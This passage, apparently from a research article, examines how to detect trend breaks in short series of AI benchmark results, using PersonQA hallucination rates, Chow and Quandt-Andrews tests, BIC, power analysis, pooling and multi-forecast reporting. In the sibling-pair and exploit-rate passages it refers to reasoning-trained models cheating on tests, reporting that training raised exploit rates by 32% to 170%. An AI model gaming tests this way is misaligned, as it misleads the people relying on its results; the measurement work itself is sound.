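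Epoch AI checked the stability of its results by dropping one observation at a time and seeing whether a different curve came out best. The PersonQA lines would fail a similar check. The hallucination rate of the reasoning models rises by 1.5 points per month with o3 included but falls by 1.0 point per month without it, close to the 1.2-point fall for the other two models. Dropping o3 would also leave only four models to determine four coefficients, so no break test could be run.

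### Does o3 belong on the earlier line?

Chow's method also works for a single new observation, by checking whether the new score falls inside a prediction interval. This version gives a very different result for o3. The first four models lie close to a line that falls by 1.2 percentage points per month. The line predicts a rate of 15.6% for April 2025, with a 95% interval from 7.6% to 23.5%, but o3's actual rate was 33%, above the top of that interval.

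The same five scores therefore give different answers depending on how the forecaster divides them:

| Comparison | F | Needed for 5% significance | Probability of an F this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models against the others | 1.7 | 199.5 | 48% |
| GPT-4o against the four later models | 1.4 | 18.5 | 36% |
| o3 against the four earlier models | 89 | 18.5 | 1.1% |

The last row is decent evidence that something changed with o3, but not that reasoning training in general caused a break, because two of the four earlier models also had that training. The result fits better with a change specific to o3, such as its tool training or its larger amount of reinforcement learning.

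Even that result is fragile. A forecaster would test o3 for a break only after noticing that it looked odd, and any of the five models might have looked odd. A standard correction for this multiplies the probability by five, raising it from 1.1% to about 5.5%. The result also depends on which version of o1 OpenAI tested. With the later version's rate of 16% instead of 20%, F drops from 89 to 21, and the uncorrected probability rises to 4.5%.

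Hansen adds that the Chow test requires normally distributed errors when used at the end of a series, which nobody can check with five models. A newer test avoids that assumption by comparing the latest misses with those in earlier stretches of the same length. But o3 can be compared with only four earlier models, so even if nothing had changed, it would have the largest miss roughly one time in five.

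### Searching for the date

The Chow test requires a date or grouping chosen in advance. When the date is unknown, a forecaster can calculate F for every possible date and keep the largest value. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, trace this idea to Quandt in 1960 and its general theory to Andrews in 1993. The largest of many F values tends to be high even when there is no break, so the Quandt-Andrews test needs a higher threshold than the Chow test. It also excludes dates near either end, where one of the two fits would have too little data. Hansen recommends leaving out the first and last 15% of the series, which makes the test weak at detecting the recent breaks that forecasters care about most.

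In the PersonQA series, only two possible break dates leave at least two models on each side. The better-fitting one falls between o1 and GPT-4.5, and its F statistic of 69 is well below even the ordinary threshold of 199.5. A break there would also be strange, because it would group GPT-4.5, which had the lowest hallucination rate, with o3, which had the highest.

The published thresholds for this test come from theory about very long series. Hansen applied the test to quarterly US GDP from 1960 to 2011, about 200 observations. By the published thresholds, the evidence for a break was strong, with a p-value of 0.008. Hansen then recalculated the p-value by running the test on simulated data with no break, and it rose to 0.106, which is not significant. The best estimate of the break date was the end of 1980, but the 90% interval ran from 1979 to 1982 by one method and from 1981 to 2011 by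 another.

The Bai-Perron tests can search for several breaks. This matters because a temporary departure from a trend involves two breaks, one when the series leaves its path and another when it returns. Casini and Perron note that a test for one break has difficulty detecting this pattern, in which the first and third periods are alike. They recommend testing first for any number of breaks up to a maximum, then checking whether each additional break improves the fit enough to justify including it. A search that starts with one break and adds more can stop too early.

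Fitting two breaks requires three lines, which have six coefficients in total, but PersonQA has results for only five models. The theory behind the test also assumes that every segment grows in proportion to the series, but the "before" segment has almost stopped growing.

### Why BIC finds a break

Forecasters often choose between one line and two with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for every extra coefficient. For fits like these it is:

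BIC = n × ln(SSE / n) + (number of coefficients) × ln(n)

A lower BIC is better. On the PersonQA data, the BIC is 20.3 for one line and 16.2 for two, so two lines are better by this measure, although the Chow test did not detect a break.

The disagreement comes from the small sample. With five models, the penalty for a second line's two coefficients is so small that two lines have the lower BIC whenever they cut the SSE by about half or more. If all five models came from a single line with normally distributed scatter, two lines would still have the lower BIC 72% of the time. With the same kind of split, that error rate falls to 11% for 17 models and 3% for 50.

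A BIC result deserves some weight when the series is long, but almost none when it has only five releases. Even for longer series, Casini and Perron report simulations in which a sequence of significance tests estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did.

### Statistical power

The Chow test found no significant break between reasoning models and the others, but this is not evidence that they form one series, because the test rules out very little. If reasoning training can shift only the level and not the slope, the best estimate of the shift is +1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −35 to +38. That interval includes changes larger than any hallucination rate in the series.

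Power calculations, which can be done before collecting any data, show the same problem. Suppose reasoning training adds 13 percentage points, the size of the rise from o1 to o3, and individual models scatter around their line by 3 points. That scatter favors the test, since the two-line fit estimates it at 5.9. Even so, the Chow test with separate lines would detect the shift only about 18% of the time. The shift would have to be about 75 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time, the usual standard.

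Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades because they often evaluate a new policy by comparing the trend before and after it. Beard, Brown and Shahab (2025), in *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research*, warn that a non-significant result from a study with low power does not necessarily mean there was no effect. They cite a common rule of thumb of 50 to 100 observation periods, but consider such rules crude because the number needed depends on the size of the effect and the noise in the data. OpenAI released the five PersonQA models an average of 2.75 months apart, so a series of 50 at that pace would take about 11 years.

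Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, lists other, less demanding rules, which recommend at least 3, 8 or 10 observations on each side of the change. But in Linden's simulations, series with 10 observations in total consistently gave unreliable estimates. With 20 observations and moderate correlation between neighboring errors, a jump in level had to be three times the size of the random shocks to have an 80% chance of detection.

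That correlation matters for AI models too. If one model hallucinates more than its trend predicts, its successor may do so as well, because developers reuse data and training methods. In most of Linden's simulations, effects had to be larger to be detected when the correlation was higher. o1-preview and o1 are closely related models released three months apart, so the PersonQA series probably contains less information than five independent models would.

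A break test can also give a negative result because a change fell just short of its threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined scores from many benchmarks and looked for times when progress at least doubled in speed. The slope rose by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, which is just below that threshold but does not show that progress was steady.

### A significant result can mislead too

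Break tests compare one straight line with two. If the true trend is a smooth curve, they will find a break anyway. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proves this for trends that steadily accelerate. Given enough data, the test rejects the single line and picks a break date on which nothing happened. An exploit rate that rose gradually as developers used more reinforcement learning could produce the same result.

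Testing again after each release also raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Repeated tests on a growing series share data, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%. Vera-Valdés tested global temperatures over 432 overlapping periods and raised the threshold to account for all of them. With that correction, the main method detected acceleration in only three of five temperature datasets, even though each had hundreds of monthly observations.

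The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had 20 models released since 2023 design experiments for eight AI research tasks. One measure was the leading models' efficiency, meaning how little computing they needed to match a human expert's result. It doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. The other measure, the quality of the final result regardless of computing, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Only the efficiency trend broke, even though both measures came from the same models working on the same tasks. Likewise, a break in the exploit rate would not imply a break in how much damage the cheating does.

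### More questions do not add releases

Adding questions to a test is much easier than waiting for new models, and it makes each score more precise. If a model hallucinates on 33% of 1,000 questions, the standard error, or typical chance error, is about 1.5 percentage points. With 4,000 questions, it falls to about 0.7. Asking the same 1,000 questions four times helps less, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, cites work showing that accounting for repeated questions can make standard errors more than three times as large as those researchers usually report.

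Asking more questions can settle whether o3 hallucinated more than o1 on PersonQA. With 1,000 questions per model, a gap of 13 points would be almost seven times its standard error, so the random choice of questions couldn't explain it. But that comparison doesn't show whether the next reasoning model will resemble o1 or o3.

For a trend line, the scatter between models matters more than the error from using a limited number of questions. If models would differ from their trend by 3 points even with unlimited questions, the total scatter is about 3.3 points with 1,000 questions and 3.1 with 4,000. Quadrupling the number of questions therefore hardly improves the estimate of the trend, which still rests on only five models.

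When there are only a few data points, the estimated effect can depend heavily on the choice of model, even if each point is precise. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* (van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens, 2024) used mathematics scores from more than 42,000 pupils in Dutch schools to estimate how school closures affected learning. One group of pupils had only three test dates after the first closure. The simplest model estimated that their rate of progress had fallen by 7.3 points. Adding terms for a second closure and for a natural curve in learning changed that estimate to a rise of 38.5 points. Because the sample was so large, the reported standard error was at most 0.5 in every version, even though the sign of the estimate depended on the model.

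In simulations by van Leeuwen and colleagues, the power to detect a jump depended mostly on the number of pupils, while the power to detect a change in slope depended on the number of test dates. The first finding probably doesn't carry over to AI models. It applies when differences between pupils are the main source of noise, but each new AI model can also depart from the trend as a whole.

### Rerunning old models

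The most direct way to lengthen a series is to run old and new models on one fixed test. If OpenAI added three older chatbots to the PersonQA series, the Chow test would have four spare observations instead of one, and the F statistic needed for significance would fall from 199.5 to 6.9.

This design works only if the old models are still available in their original versions and the test measures the same behavior in all of them. Jaffe and Sherburn's study shows how hard that is. They had to give GPT-4 and GPT-4o a simpler set of actions than newer models, and two of the newest models refused one of the eight tasks. Their efficiency measure also could not rank models that performed far below the human expert, so they compared older models with GPT-4 and converted the results. Exploit rates similarly cannot rank models that are too weak to cheat.

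### Subtracting the training effect

Sibling pairs let a forecaster keep the older data without lengthening the series. The forecaster can estimate the effect of reasoning training from the pairs, remove it from the reasoning models' scores, and fit one line to all the releases. This leaves only an intercept and a slope to estimate from the releases.

Using the pairs to adjust the series assumes that the effect is the same in both, but the effect varies too much among the available pairs for that to be safe. In the four pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, the relative increase in exploit rate ranged from 32% to 170%. If a reasoning model cheats in 13.5% of runs, its rate without the training would be 10.2% under the smallest of these effects and 5.0% under the largest. The forecaster has to account for that range in the forecast instead of subtracting an average and treating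 it as exact. Pairs from the same developer as the series would help most, but usually only the developer has them.

### Pooling developers

Several short series can support a conclusion that none of them supports alone. Casini and Perron report that analyzing related series together can make estimates substantially more precise, and that correctly assuming some coefficients stay the same makes tests more powerful. A forecaster could give each developer its own intercept and slope but estimate one level shift, d, for all of them.

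Suppose four developers each have a series with the same timing as the PersonQA one, and the scatter is again 3 points. With one developer, the standard error of d is 2.9 points. Five models minus three coefficients leaves two spare observations, so the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors, or 12.6 points, in each direction. With four developers, the standard error halves to 1.5 points. Twenty models minus nine coefficients leaves 11 spare observations, so the interval extends 2.2 standard errors, or 3.2 points, in each direction.

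| Design | Level shift with an 80% chance of detection (points) |
|---|---|
| One developer, level and slope may both change | 75 |
| One developer, only the level may change | 17 |
| Four developers, one shared level shift | 4.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from assuming that the slope stays the same. That assumption is hard to check, so a forecaster who makes it should say so. If reasoning training changes the slope, the jump estimated with this design will be some average of the growing gap.

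The PersonQA series also helps because it includes GPT-4.5, a late model without reasoning training. If all the later models were reasoning models, the four-developer figure would rise from 4.5 to 8.6 points.

The more serious assumption is that all four developers have the same shift. The wide differences between developers in Thaman's benchmark suggest that they don't. If the true shifts vary between developers with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for the average shift widens from 3.2 points to about 17 in each direction. The pooled estimate would then apply to the average developer and be a poor guide to any particular one. Pooling also assumes that the developers' errors are independent, which is false if the developers copy one another's methods or train on one another's outputs.

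### Forecasting from the newer models alone

A forecaster who is confident that the old data no longer applies can discard it. Hansen recommends splitting a series at the estimated break and using only the later part. This simple rule seems to work about as well as more complicated ones, but it assumes that the break is real, its date is right and no other break has happened since.

Fitting a line to only the three reasoning models with PersonQA results makes the forecast interval much wider. The line predicts a hallucination rate of 37% for a model released in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but the 95% interval extends 145 points in each direction, so it includes every possible rate. Assuming that the reasoning models have no trend gives a forecast of 25% with an interval from 0% to 59%, which is still too wide to be much use.

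Discarding old data can therefore make a forecast worse even when there was a break, so a forecaster who believes in a small break can still sensibly leave it out of the model. Including the older models biases the forecast, but it also reduces the random error in estimating the line. With the timing of the PersonQA series and a scatter of 3 points, a single line through all the data would forecast August 2025 better as long as ignoring the break biased that forecast by less than about 3.7 points.

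### Reporting more than one forecast

The last option is to publish a forecast under each plausible model instead of letting a weak test choose between them. For a reasoning model released in August 2025, the PersonQA data gives:

| Assumption | Forecast hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One line through all five models | 24 |
| A separate line for reasoning models | 37 |
| o3 was a temporary departure from the line through the first four | 11 |

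This design assumes that at least one of the listed models is close to the truth, so it can still fail if a developer does something new, such as training an AI model to abstain far more often. The user also has to decide how much weight to give each forecast, based mostly on evidence from outside the series, such as sibling pairs or the developer's disclosures about training.

Choosing the model that best fits past data would hide this uncertainty. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) describes capability as the sum of a base component and a reasoning component, each with its own growth curve. Because few AI models were available, it judged the curves by how well they fit the data used to estimate them. The best-fitting version, published in February, predicted that capabilities would level off in the near future, while METR's model predicted that they would rise ever faster.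 By October, Jaffe and Sherburn had found research efficiency doubling every three months, with no sign of a plateau.
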